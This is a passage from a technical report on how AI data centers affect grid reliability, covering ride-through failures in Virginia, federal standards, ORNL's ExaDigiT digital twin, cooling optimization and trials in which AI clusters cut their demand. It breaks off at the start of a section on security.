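Within seconds, automatic governors slow the rise by reducing the steam or water that drives the generators. Over the next few minutes, the control center adjusts selected plants and batteries until the frequency is back at 60 Hz. A grid that relies more on solar panels and wind turbines has fewer heavy machines spinning in step, so it has less time to respond unless the converters on those sources imitate the machines' effect.

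Voltage has to stay within limits too, but it varies from place to place. Voltage drops along heavily loaded lines, and utilities raise it again with capacitors. If the load disappears while the capacitors are still connected, the voltage rises too high.

### Demand that swings during training

The GPUs in a training job calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. Power use drops during the pause and jumps when calculation resumes. It also drops when the computers save a copy of the model or when a fault stops the job. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training its Llama 3 models in 2024. Frontier's demand varies by about 20 MW in normal operation, so demand at a campus ten times larger could plausibly swing by about 200 MW.

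On the system in the example, a 100 MW swing would initially change the frequency by less than 0.01 Hz per second, which poses little threat. Its effect on local voltage can be more serious, and so can the rhythm of repeated swings. Groups of generators in different regions naturally speed up and slow down against each other, often once every few seconds. A training job whose power use rises and falls at the same pace can strengthen that motion.

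The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces grid reliability standards, has observed such oscillations. They developed within seconds and left operators little or no time to respond, according to *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (Wilson, Li and Grostefon, 2026).

A battery can hide the swings from the grid. If a site's demand alternates between 100 MW and 40 MW every five seconds, a battery can supply 30 MW in the high periods and absorb 30 MW in the low ones, so the grid sees a steady 70 MW. Each half-cycle moves only

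$$30 \text{ MW} \times 5 \text{ s} = 150 \text{ megajoules} \approx 42 \text{ kWh}$$

which is less than many electric cars store. However, the equipment must handle 30 MW in both directions and repeat the cycle 8,640 times a day. That would wear out many batteries, so capacitors may be a better choice for the fastest swings.

Software can also limit how quickly the GPUs raise their power use, or give them meaningless calculations during the pauses. Filling the pauses completely would hold the same site at 100 MW but use 43% more energy than the training needs. Slowing or moving jobs avoids that waste, though it usually takes longer to carry out.

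Utilities still lack good data for judging these remedies. In October 2025, Idaho National Laboratory held a workshop with more than 100 data center developers, utilities, equipment suppliers and others. The workshop report, *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (Enriquez-Contreras, Alam and colleagues, 2025), recommends standard ways to measure fast changes in demand and a shared library of tested models of AI loads. Without such a library, utilities have to model each new site themselves, and they may demand costly safeguards simply because they do not know how the site will behave.

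### Disconnecting together during a fault

When a short circuit occurs on a power line, breakers usually cut the line off within a few hundredths of a second. Until they do, voltage drops across the surrounding area. Many server power supplies can run for only about 20 milliseconds without input, so it makes sense for a data center's backup system to switch to batteries. Problems arise when many sites switch at once and stay off the grid after the voltage has recovered.

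About 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid this way in Virginia on July 10, 2024. Wilson and colleagues report that the load disappeared from 60 connection points at 25 substations. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, cites NERC's finding of six faults that lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds each. About 1,260 MW of the load left at the third voltage dip.

The timing suggests that the backup systems count voltage dips. NERC's slides, Bauer (2025), *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, call this a "3 strikes you're out" approach. A typical system tolerates one or two dips within a minute, but after a third it treats the grid as unreliable and moves the site to backup power, sometimes until a technician switches it back.

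This conflicts with how utilities test a damaged line. Many faults, such as a lightning strike or a falling branch, clear on their own, so breakers automatically reconnect the line. If the damage is permanent, every attempt causes another dip. Each dip reaches hundreds of backup systems at once, and those with similar settings reach their limit together.

#### The larger event of July 2026

The 2026 event began when one wire of a 230,000-volt line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the sleeve overheat. The line's protection worked as designed and cleared the fault in two or three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. The breakers then tried several times to reconnect the line, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), which includes preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility.

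Data centers with 2,970 MW of load disconnected in a first wave. Losing that load raised the voltage so much that another 1,099 MW disconnected. Operators and automatic equipment then switched off capacitors, and operators connected reactors, which are coils that lower voltage. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
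| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
| Time to clear each fault | 42–66 milliseconds | About 33–50 milliseconds |

The 2026 figures don't fully agree. Dominion's two waves add up to 4,069 MW, more than the reported total. PJM, the regional grid operator, recorded almost the whole drop by 7:56:45 a.m., nearly a minute before the time Dominion gave for the second wave.

PJM was serving almost exactly 100,000 MW that morning. If it had been an isolated system like the one in the example, instantly losing 3,800 MW of load would have raised the frequency by nearly 0.3 Hz per second, passing the recorded peak in a third of a second. The actual rise was much slower because the load disconnected gradually and because PJM shares the eastern US grid with its neighbors. Flows out of PJM jumped from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds, so other regions absorbed most of the surplus.

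PJM brought its imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC allows. The event was therefore manageable, but it was two and a half times as large as the 2024 event or a similar one in February 2025. It could also have been larger, because Dominion's two main clusters of data centers have reached loads of 4,248 MW and 2,186 MW, though not necessarily at the same time.

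#### Rules for riding through

The remedy is a ride-through requirement, which specifies the depth and duration of voltage dips that a customer must tolerate without disconnecting. It can also set how soon the customer must return to its earlier demand. The computers may still run on batteries during the dip, provided the site returns to grid power promptly and smoothly. Some data centers could probably comply by changing their settings, while others would need new equipment.

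Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said data centers were "disconnecting too early", according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. He compared the problem to an earlier one with wind and solar plants, whose converters also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM and its members approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants in 2019.

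Texas has been the first to act on data centers that drop off the grid. Wilson and colleagues report that its grid operator, ERCOT, has had more than 25 incidents in which 100 to 450 MW of computing load dropped out. Cooper (2026) reports in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that Texas now has a ride-through standard and that the first sites built to it are about to open. Cooper runs ON.energy, which sells battery systems for such sites, and so has an interest in strict rules. The sites' behavior in their first real faults will be much better evidence of whether the standard works.

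### Waiting for a connection

Before a utility connects a large customer, engineers simulate the grid with the new load on its busiest days and with important lines out of service. If a line would overload, the grid needs a new line or a replacement transformer, and either can take years. Developers apply for several sites and later abandon some of them. Each withdrawal can change which upgrades the remaining projects need, so the engineers have to repeat the study.

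Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues found that developers can build data centers faster than utilities can complete this process. Participants in the Idaho workshop were losing interest in sites that rely on the grid alone. Utilities wanted better information about planned demand, such as hourly forecasts, which developers could supply cheaply.

New power plants also have to wait to connect. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, has about 125,000 MW of proposed generation and storage in its study process, according to *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026). Many of those projects may never be built, so the capacity actually added could be much smaller.

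Several changes could shorten the wait. ERCOT has begun to study a batch of large requests together instead of one at a time. PJM has proposed a single one-year review of new loads and new generators (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

Conditional connection is faster still. A data center can connect before the upgrades are finished if it lets the grid operator cut its supply when the system is under strain. Under an earlier PJM process, a large data center that wanted ordinary service would probably have had to wait for every necessary upgrade, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*. With conditional connection, the data center may gain several years of operation, but it loses some computing when its supply is cut.

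### The workshop's bargain on flexibility

At ORNL's February workshop, EPRI proposed a similar arrangement, in which data centers would get a faster connection in exchange for a few hours of flexibility. The loss of computing could be small. A 100 MW data center that cut its demand by a quarter for 50 hours a year would use 1,250 MWh less, about 0.14% of its annual use at full power. Whether 50 hours would be enough depends on the region, because some grids are short of power only on a few hot afternoons and others on long winter nights.

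PJM's experience last summer shows that data centers may need to cut their power use for longer than "a few hours". PJM already pays some customers to cut their use on request. On July 2, 2026, it called on all of them, for an expected reduction of about 6,113 MW, according to PJM (2026). It called on about 5,037 MW the next day, the second hot day in a row, when some customers had to reduce their use for nine hours, from noon until 9 p.m. A battery sized for four hours would run out by late afternoon, and the data center would then have to slow its computing or start its generators.

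Workshop participants also discussed an emergency order under which grid operators drew on backup generators. The Virginia event in July later showed how much capacity these generators can offer, when they and the batteries took over about 3,800 MW of load with almost no warning. The sudden transfer disturbed the grid that morning, but a similar transfer could relieve it on a hot afternoon if an operator requested it in advance and sites switched over gradually. However, most backup generators burn diesel, and air-quality permits usually limit their running hours. Computers already running on backup power also have less protection if it fails.

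DOE's principle at the workshop was "do no harm". At a minimum, this should mean that a new data center leaves the grid no less reliable than before. A site could meet this standard by riding through faults and smoothing its demand, without offering any flexibility. The institute's hypothesis that data centers can help steady the grid is more ambitious.

TVA, which supplies ORNL's power, described the difficulty of forecasting demand. A utility builds unneeded plants and lines if it overestimates demand and runs short of power if it underestimates it. Flexible customers reduce the harm from either mistake because the utility can ask them to use less power while it adds capacity.

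### Warnings and federal rules as of December 2026

Supply is already tight in some regions. PJM buys commitments from power plants in advance through an auction. The auction for June 2027 to May 2028 fell 6,600 MW short of what PJM needs for reliable service, according to an order from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2026). PJM already counts contracts for flexible demand as part of its supply, so the 6,113 MW of flexible demand it used in July, though nearly as large as the shortfall, would not reduce it.

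NERC expects peak demand to rise 24% with new data centers, and its president has spoken of a "five-alarm fire" for reliability, according to headlines in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. But the outlook in the central United States has improved, according to a report in the same collection, because forecasts there show new supply growing faster than demand.

#### Standards for computing loads

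NERC issued its highest level of alert on May 4, 2026, for the third time in its 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). The alert required seven actions, including better models and studies of computing loads. It applied to companies already registered with NERC, which had until August 3 to report on their progress, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). Companies do not have to register with NERC as data center owners, so the alert reached data center owners only through their utilities.

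That is likely to change, because on July 16 FERC ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year. The proposed rules would apply to computing sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100,000 volts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An owner that broke them could face a penalty of up to $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to Wilson and colleagues. Frontier, at 28 MW, would fall below the size threshold, as would Lux.

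NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, and PJM submitted a separate one (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first standards cover areas such as connection requirements, studies, modeling data and operation. They do not set a ride-through minimum, which NERC expects to add in 2027. The country will therefore probably enter next summer without a national rule against the behavior that caused the Virginia event, although regions can set their own.

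#### Rules for new connections

In October 2025, DOE proposed a single national policy under which FERC would take authority over all large loads that connect directly to the interstate transmission system. States objected, and many commenters warned of lawsuits. FERC instead issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, because it expected that to be faster and less open to legal challenge, according to the National Law Review.

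The orders, which FERC issued on June 18, 2026, told each operator to defend its rules for large loads or change them. They covered five subjects:

- faster studies of new connections
- protection against shifting transmission costs to other customers
- data centers that share a site with a power plant
- new kinds of service for flexible loads
- studies of power plants built to serve large loads nearby

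Five grid operators had filed reforms by mid-November, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). Other parties have until December 15 to respond, according to the energy research group RMI, so FERC has yet to rule on the plans.

FERC has accepted some terms for conditional connection and rejected others. In June, it accepted certain terms for three new services in PJM for data centers that share a site with a generator, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). On October 9, it rejected most of a broader PJM plan that would have curtailed large loads that did not bring matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM's large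 load interconnection plan* (2026).

The June orders don't bind TVA, ORNL's closest utility partner, because it is outside the six regions. FERC only encouraged utilities like TVA to make similar changes. TVA can therefore try out flexible connections without waiting for FERC to approve a regional plan, but it is under less pressure to do so.

### What ORNL can test

ORNL can help most by finding out how a particular piece of equipment will behave in a fault, and hardware-in-the-loop testing suits this well. A computer simulates the grid and recalculates its voltages thousands of times a second. An amplifier applies those voltages to a real device, such as a backup power unit. Sensors measure the current the device draws and send the readings to the simulation, so the device affects the simulated grid much as it would a real one.

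Engineers could, for example, apply the sequence of voltages recorded in Virginia to backup units from several makers to see which units disconnect at the third dip and whether changing their settings prevents it. They could then simulate hundreds of similar units to find out whether the first wave of disconnections raises the voltage enough to trigger a second.

The results could improve load models, the equations that predict how much power a customer will draw as voltage and frequency change. Older models mainly describe motors, lights and heaters, which usually stay connected through a short voltage dip. A data center model also needs to include the voltage at which the batteries take over, how many dips the system will tolerate, and how long it takes to return to grid power. To validate the model, engineers run it with the voltages recorded during a real fault and compare its prediction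 with the measured demand. A utility that used an unvalidated model might expect 3,800 MW of demand to stay connected during a fault when it would disconnect.

GRID-C has more than a dozen laboratories for such work, including one for hardware-in-the-loop testing of protection equipment. It has over 75 staff and offers companies fast-track agreements to use its equipment. It also develops inexpensive sensors that record voltage and current waveforms, which could supply the measurements a load model needs. ORNL describes these facilities but gives no results from tests on a data center load. Its released measurements from Frontier can help model normal demand, but a ride-through model needs recordings from actual faults.

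ORNL also has a test bed for networked microgrids. A microgrid can separate from the main grid, run on its own generators and batteries, and reconnect later. Before it reconnects, its controller has to match the grid's voltage, frequency and phase, or a damaging surge of current can flow. A data center with its own power supply works much the same way, and the Virginia sites lacked a controlled way to disconnect and reconnect. Once a controller works in the laboratory, ORNL can test it at full scale on part of its own electricity network.

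Equipment tests can reveal a bad setting at any scale, but size is still a limitation, and Enriquez-Contreras and colleagues list scaling up from kilowatts to megawatts as a research gap. Predicting how a region will respond to several thousand megawatts of data centers also requires data from utilities and site owners.

### Supporting the grid or leaving it

Some developers would rather build their own power plants than wait for the grid. A site with gas turbines or other generators can open before a new transmission line is ready, and distant grid faults won't necessarily affect it. Participants in the Idaho workshop showed strong interest in combining on-site generation, batteries and a grid connection. They also showed considerable interest in nuclear power, but they were not a neutral sample, because the organizers had called the meeting to discuss nuclear-powered data centers. Despite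 their interest, they doubted that new reactors would be available soon enough.

Leaving the grid entirely makes training harder to support. Consider a data center with 250 MW of its own generators, an H of 4 seconds and a sudden 50 MW swing in demand:

$$\frac{60 \times 50}{2 \times 4 \times 250} = 1.5 \text{ Hz per second}$$

That is 400 times as fast as the same swing would move the frequency of the 100,000 MW system. The site would need fast batteries to keep its own generators running steadily. It would also need its own spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns. On a large grid, millions of customers share the spare generators.

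Keeping a grid connection solves much of this, but the grid must then be ready to supply the site when its plant fails. When calculating charges for grid service, PJM lets a site offset no more than 50 MW of its load with its own generation, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). A large data center therefore cannot avoid most of its grid charges by building a plant next door.

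The claim that data centers can strengthen the grid is credible for sites that ride through faults, smooth their own demand and cut back when asked. The technology for all three already exists, and PJM's requests in July show that grid operators can use thousands of megawatts of flexible demand. So far, though, the best-documented large effect of data centers on the grid is the disturbance in Virginia. A developer in a hurry may find it practical to build its own power plant with a grid connection, which could also help other customers if the operator agreed to export power during shortages. A fully separate site would keep its demand off the grid but couldn't provide any of this support.

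## Simulating and operating a data center as one system

Before committing to cut a data center's demand on the grid, its operator has to know which jobs will slow down, how far the power will fall and how the cooling will respond. ORNL's open-source digital twin, ExaDigiT, calculates these effects together for a supercomputer. In three basic tests, its power estimates were within 5% of Frontier's measured power. The best evidence that AI computers can cut their demand on request comes from trials elsewhere, in Phoenix and London, on clusters of no more than 256 GPUs.

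### How ExaDigiT works

ExaDigiT has three linked parts, which Brewer, Wojda and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale*. One simulates jobs and electricity, another simulates cooling, and the third displays the results.

The job and power simulator imitates Frontier's scheduler, the software that decides which jobs run on which of the 9,472 nodes, each a server with one CPU and four GPUs. For each job, the simulator needs the number of nodes, the running time and how busy the processors were at 15-second intervals. It can start jobs at their actual start times or apply a rule such as first come, first served. It can also generate a realistic stream of jobs.

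For every simulated second, it adds up the power of each node's parts:

$$P_{\text{node}} = P_{\text{CPU}} + 4P_{\text{GPU}} + 184 \text{ W}$$

The 184 watts cover memory, storage and network connections. A CPU draws 90 watts when idle and 280 at full load, and a GPU draws 88 and 560. A whole node therefore draws 626 watts when idle and 2,704 at full load. About 6% of the electricity entering a rack turns into heat in two conversion steps before it reaches the nodes, so at full load the nodes need

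$$\frac{9{,}472 \times 2{,}704 \text{ W}}{0.94} \approx 27.2 \text{ MW}$$

Network switches and coolant pumps bring the total to about 28 MW.

Every 15 simulated seconds, the program passes the heat from each of the 25 coolant distribution units to the cooling model. The model's only other input is the outdoor wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool water. The model represents the plant as a network of pipes, pumps, heat exchangers and towers, and simulates the controllers that change pump speeds and switch towers on and off. It calculates 317 values at each step, including temperatures, pressures, flow rates and the PUE.

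The visual model shows Frontier and its cooling plant in three dimensions, on a laptop or through an augmented-reality headset. It can help a technician find a hot cabinet if it receives good data. Argonne has a similar prototype for its Aurora supercomputer, but it still displays synthetic processor activity and temperatures, as Shilpika, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Object Model Analysis of a Supercomputer with Digital Twin*.

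ExaDigiT simulates a day in about nine minutes, or three without the cooling model, so an operator could compare several plans for a hot afternoon that morning. But the 2024 version does not control Frontier, and its electrical model begins at the racks. ORNL says the institute will use ExaDigiT to study how computing interacts with the grid, which will also require a model of the grid.

### Replaying six months of Frontier's work

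Brewer and colleagues used ExaDigiT to replay 183 days of Frontier's records dated between September 2023 and March 2024. In the replay, the machine completed an average of 1,575 jobs a day and drew 16.9 MW. Jadhav and Liu give a much lower average of about 12 MW for 2023, and the difference in dates may not fully explain the gap.

The published power errors come from three fixed conditions, not from the replay as a whole:

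| Condition | Measured power | ExaDigiT's result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nodes idle | 7.4 MW | 7.24 MW | 2.1% |
| Linpack, the test used for the Top500 list | 21.3 MW | 22.3 MW | 4.7% |
| All processors at full load | 27.4 MW | 28.2 MW | 3.1% |

These errors are small, but the replay was an easier test than it sounds. Frontier's records show how much power each processor drew, not how hard it worked, so the researchers converted power into activity and the simulator converted it back. The replay could therefore check the estimates for electrical conversion losses and other equipment, but it could not test whether ExaDigiT can predict the power use of a new job. An operator would need that prediction to plan tomorrow's cut.

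The cooling model's PUE was within 1.4% of the value measured over about 24 hours in April 2024. Frontier's PUE is about 1.05, so a 1.4% error equals nearly a third of the overhead. The model is accurate enough to estimate the electricity bill but not to judge a small improvement in cooling.

The most useful result is ExaDigiT's estimate of power conversion losses, which average 1.14 MW, or 6.74% of the power, and peak at 1.84 MW. The average loss costs about $900,000 a year and exceeds the 0.5–1.1 MW that Frontier's cooling plant and other overhead use.

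The team then changed the equipment in the model. Supplying the racks with 380-volt DC raised the efficiency from 93.3% to 97.3% and saved $542,000 a year. The real saving would be smaller, because the test simply removed the racks' rectifiers, and other equipment would still have to convert the grid's AC to DC. A second test switched rectifiers on only as needed, so that each ran near its best efficiency, with a reported gain of 0.1%, worth $120,000 a year. The other results imply an electricity price of about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a 0.1% gain would be worth only about $13,000, so either the 0.1% or the $120,000 is probably wrong.

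Researchers have since made the scheduler easier to change. *HPC Digital Twins for Evaluating Scheduling Policies* (2025) describes an extension that lets users try their own scheduling rules and see the effects on power and cooling. Hewlett Packard Enterprise has also used ExaDigiT to model the LUMI supercomputer in Finland, Adastra in France and Setonix in Australia, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility.

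### Finding better cooling settings

ExaDigiT's developers focused on making their model match measurements. Jadhav and Liu, at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, built a separate model from Frontier's 2023 records to search for settings that use less energy.

Their program chose the water flow for every ten-minute period of the year, and in some runs the supply temperature too. It had to keep the returning water at or below 42 °C, which is 3 °C under the equipment's limit. Pump power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so even a modest reduction in flow saves a lot of power. Warmer supply water reduces the work of the cooling tower fans, which used 73% of the cooling energy in the model, but it means the pumps can't be slowed as much.

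| Control method | Cooling energy per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Existing settings | 1,814 MWh | – |
| Adjust only the flow | 1,444 MWh | 20.4% |
| Adjust flow and temperature freely | 1,268 MWh | 30.1% |
| Adjust both, but gradually | 1,309 MWh | 27.8% |

The free adjustments sometimes changed the flow by 189 kilograms a second in one step, which could send damaging pressure surges through the pipes. The gradual method allowed changes of at most 50 kilograms a second and 1 °C every ten minutes. These limits reduced the saving by only 2.3 percentage points.

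The gap between the ideal and what ORNL could use in practice is probably wider. Ten-minute records don't capture the sudden changes in load that make Frontier hard to cool, and the fan model is simplified. If pump power rose with the square of the flow instead of the cube, the gradual method would save 21.3%. Jadhav and Liu also note that ORNL might have to modify its controls to set the supply temperature independently.

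Jadhav and Liu's validation is also weaker than it looks. Their model predicted the temperature of the returning water from the recorded heat load, but the dataset's creators had calculated that heat load from the same temperature. The model used a specific heat 6% lower than the dataset's, so it would overstate each temperature rise by about 6%. That is 0.5 °C for a rise of 8 °C and 0.8 °C for one of 13.8 °C, which accounts for nearly all of the reported error. The test confirms the arithmetic but provides little evidence of how the plant would behave at new settings.

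The study also gives inconsistent figures for one of its main claims. In the abstract, Frontier's flow is 2.9 times the safe minimum, but in the results the median is 1.5 times. The lower figure fits the table's first saving, for which the average flow fell from 257 to 163 kilograms a second.

In a follow-up in May 2026, Jadhav and Liu compared 611 ways of dividing the 25 coolant distribution units among two to six branches. The best layout saved 35.48% of the cooling energy, and Frontier's present layout saved 35.30% with the best settings. Rebuilding the pipes would therefore save only about an extra 3 MWh a year, whereas software that adjusts each branch's share of the water would save about an extra 10 MWh. These results assume that settings can change freely, so they can't fairly be compared with the gradual method's 27.8%.

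Their earlier machine-learning study of the same records found only about 85 MWh of waste a year, compared with the roughly 640 MWh that a 35.3% saving would amount to. Nobody has yet tested on the real plant which estimate is closer. Even the gradual method's 505 MWh saving would be only about 0.5% of Frontier's yearly electricity use, or about a twentieth of the conversion losses.

### How an operator cuts demand

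Changing the computing work can reduce demand much further. The gentlest way is to cap the power of each processor. Its power depends roughly on its clock speed, f, and the square of its voltage, V:

$$P \propto f V^2$$

A slower clock needs less voltage, so power falls faster than speed. Frontier's GPUs already slow their clocks when they reach their 560-watt limit. During Linpack, their clocks average 1,240 megahertz instead of the maximum 1,700, according to *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026).

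*Green500* (2026) reports that lowering the power limit on another cluster from 700 to 450 watts per GPU reduced performance by 11% and energy use by 20%. Because the work also took longer, average power fell by about 29%.

A data center operator can also pause a job after saving a copy of its progress, called a checkpoint, or let the job continue on fewer GPUs. Suppose a site's computers use 10 MW, including 3 MW for computers that answer users' requests and cannot slow down. Training job A uses 4 MW and would finish at 8 p.m. Job B uses 3 MW and would finish at 9 p.m. The grid operator asks the site to cut its power use by 2 MW from 4 to 7 p.m.

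With the same cap as in the *Green500* test, both training jobs would run at 89% speed and fall 20 minutes behind over three hours. If the operator paused job B instead, its idle nodes would still draw 23% of full power, assuming Frontier's ratio, and the pause would save 2.3 MW.

| Plan from 4 to 7 p.m. | Cut in power | Job A finishes | Job B finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 8:00 p.m. | 9:00 p.m. |
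| Cap both training jobs | 2.0 MW | 8:20 p.m. | 9:20 p.m. |
| Pause job B | 2.3 MW | 8:00 p.m. | Midnight |

The cap loses about a quarter as much computing as the pause. Pausing may still be better if nobody needs job B before morning and job A has a strict deadline. At a full site, either choice also delays the jobs waiting in line. Capping also has limits, because processors slow more sharply as the cap gets lower.

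Moving work to another region avoids the delay but requires spare computers there with the AI model already loaded. It also moves the demand to another grid. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test during a winter peak in Virginia in which engineers moved 10% of a cluster's live inference traffic to Illinois.

Pre-cooling lowers power use during a peak without cutting computing. The operator chills a store of water before the peak, then turns down the cooling equipment while the water warms up. This can help a site that relies on chillers, but the store has to be large. Absorbing the heat from 10 MW of computers for three hours, with the water warming by 5 °C, takes about 5,200 metric tons of water, roughly two Olympic swimming pools. At Frontier, where overhead is at most about 1 MW, pre-cooling could never replace a cut in computing.

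### Trials in Phoenix and London

The Phoenix trial in May 2025 used 256 NVIDIA GPUs in an Oracle data center. Software from the startup Emerald AI reduced their power by 25% for three hours on two days when local utilities expected high demand. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software lowered and restored the power over 15 minutes, without a surge afterward.

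The team sorted jobs into four groups. One group could not slow down at all, and the others could lose up to 10%, 25% or 50% of their average speed over three to six hours. Across 33 experiments with 212 jobs, every job stayed within its allowance. Jobs could still be delayed within those limits, since many training jobs were allowed to run at half speed.

The cut was also small in absolute terms. Together, these GPUs draw at most about 100 kW, so a 25% cut saves at most about 26 kW, roughly the average use of 20 homes. The researchers measured only GPU power, not the power used by the whole building. On a machine like Frontier, where GPUs account for about 80% of the power at full load, a 25% cut in GPU power lowers the total by about 20%.

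Williams and colleagues ran a harder test in London, using 96 newer GPUs in a 130 kW cluster for five days. They checked the GPU readings against power meters on the racks. The software did not know in advance when jobs would start or finish. National Grid and EPRI sent 22 requests based partly on real events, including a lightning strike in 2019 and the surge when British television viewers switch on their kettles during a break.

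These requests included more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met them all. It cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds of a surprise request, and by 40% in about a minute in other tests. It also sustained cuts of 10% to 40% for two to ten hours. High-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed because the software slowed or delayed less important ones. The jobs were training, fine-tuning and batch inference, which can be delayed, so the London results do not show how well a site full of live chatbots could respond.

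Emerald AI employees led both studies, which is a reason for caution, but the utilities and EPRI set the targets, so the company could not simply choose easy ones. The more serious uncertainty is whether the results will hold at a larger scale. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI launch flexible data center consortium* that Emerald AI and NVIDIA are working on a 100 MW flexible data center in Manassas, Virginia. That data center will be nearly 800 times as large as the London cluster.

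Colangelo and colleagues cite an estimate that the American grid could accept up to 100 GW of new data centers if those data centers cut their power use by 25% for up to 200 hours a year. The 200 hours are 2.3% of a year, although Colangelo and colleagues describe them as far less than 1%. The cuts would reduce the data centers' annual energy use by about 0.6%.

#### An alliance for flexible data centers

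On September 16, 2026, NVIDIA, Google and Emerald AI launched the AI Energy Management Alliance to win faster grid connections for data centers that can cut their power demand. It has about 20 members, including Anthropic, National Grid and the power producer Constellation. The alliance is technically a relaunch of a group founded in 2014, as Harder (2026) reported in *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*.

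The alliance launched by Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA wants rules based on how quickly, how long and how predictably a site responds, regardless of the equipment it uses. Utilities and developers would agree on these requirements before the site connects (Parker, 2026, *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance*). Connection charges would reflect any grid upgrades that the site's flexibility avoids.

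The founders would gain from such rules. NVIDIA has invested in Emerald AI and offers its own software for flexible sites. Google has agreements with utilities covering 1 GW of demand that it can reduce, so it can already offer flexibility in return for a faster connection.

Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, told Harder that only "verifiable and enforceable" cuts should qualify. Cuts are hard to verify because nobody can measure how much power a site would have used without the request. An AI cluster's demand changes from hour to hour, and an operator could make a cut look larger by running extra jobs beforehand. A limit on the total power a site may draw during a shortage would be easier to check than a paid reduction from an estimated baseline.

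### The laboratory as a testbed

ORNL could help settle such questions by measuring the computers, the cooling plant and the power supply during the same cut. Under its "lab as a testbed" approach, researchers try new equipment and software on the laboratory's campus before companies adopt them. King says the institute will allow researchers to "design, test and validate systems as a whole".

ORNL could sensibly start with a simulation in ExaDigiT, then connect real controllers to a simulated plant, and then move to a small part of the campus. Jadhav and Liu propose a pilot on part of Frontier's cooling system. Its two smaller branches suit this because they carry similar shares of the heat, about 18% and 19%. ORNL could change the pump settings in only one branch and compare the two under the same weather. If the test branch became too warm, operators could restore its old settings.

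A trial of flexible computing could follow the same pattern, with power caps on some nodes and none on others. The results would be most useful if ORNL also measured power where the campus network supplies the computer center. If pumps kept running at fixed settings, the reduction in power measured there would be smaller than the reduction measured at the GPUs.

The institute's planned software would go further by managing computing, cooling and power together. However, ORNL's descriptions of the institute include no results from a trial in which Frontier or Lux cut its demand on request.

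### From Frontier to commercial AI sites

The physics carries over best to commercial data centers, because heat exchangers, pumps and rectifiers follow the same equations there. New AI data centers with liquid cooling also resemble Frontier more than they resemble older air-cooled sites. The savings carry over less well, because much of the predicted improvement at Frontier comes from replacing fixed pump settings, and a company that already adjusts its pumps continuously has less to gain.

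Frontier's jobs ran for an average of 39 minutes in the 2024 replay, so its operators could reduce demand within an hour or so by starting fewer new ones. A commercial training run may last for weeks, so its operator has to slow or interrupt it to reduce demand. Slowing or interrupting live inference keeps users waiting, although inference is easier to move to another site. Scheduling rules that work at Frontier therefore need new tests on AI jobs.

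Ownership is another obstacle. ORNL controls the building, the computers and the scheduler, while a commercial landlord may rent space to tenants and know nothing about their computing jobs. Brewer and colleagues had trouble collecting equipment data from several organizations even for one government machine, and competing companies may be less willing to share such data. O'Brien (2026) reports in *AI-accelerated digital twins* that few commercial operators use engineering simulations in their daily work, partly because their sites used to change little and the benefit was unclear. Operators of fast-changing AI sites have a better reason to pay for these simulations.

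Commercial contracts would have to change too. Colangelo and colleagues suggest offering customers lower prices or better access to computers if they accept slower service at times. Saved electricity alone cannot fund the discount, because at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 1,400-watt GPU uses about 13 cents' worth an hour, far less than it costs to rent. For most AI companies, connecting to the grid a year or two earlier would be a much stronger incentive.

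Lux is a better place than Frontier to study these problems because it runs AI jobs and has paying users. But those users buy node-hours, and a node under a power cap does less work per hour. ORNL would have to compensate them for the lost computing or limit its first trials to the half of Lux reserved for the Genesis Mission.

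## Protecting equipment, controls and communications

When software coordinates a data center's computing, cooling and power, a software fault or an intruder can disrupt all three. ORNL proposes cyber-informed engineering for the equipment, along with quantum-safe communications, which even a powerful quantum computer should not be able to break. The laboratory has tested quantum keys on a utility's fiber network in Chattanooga, but the institute itself has published almost nothing on security.

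### Why the controls need protection too

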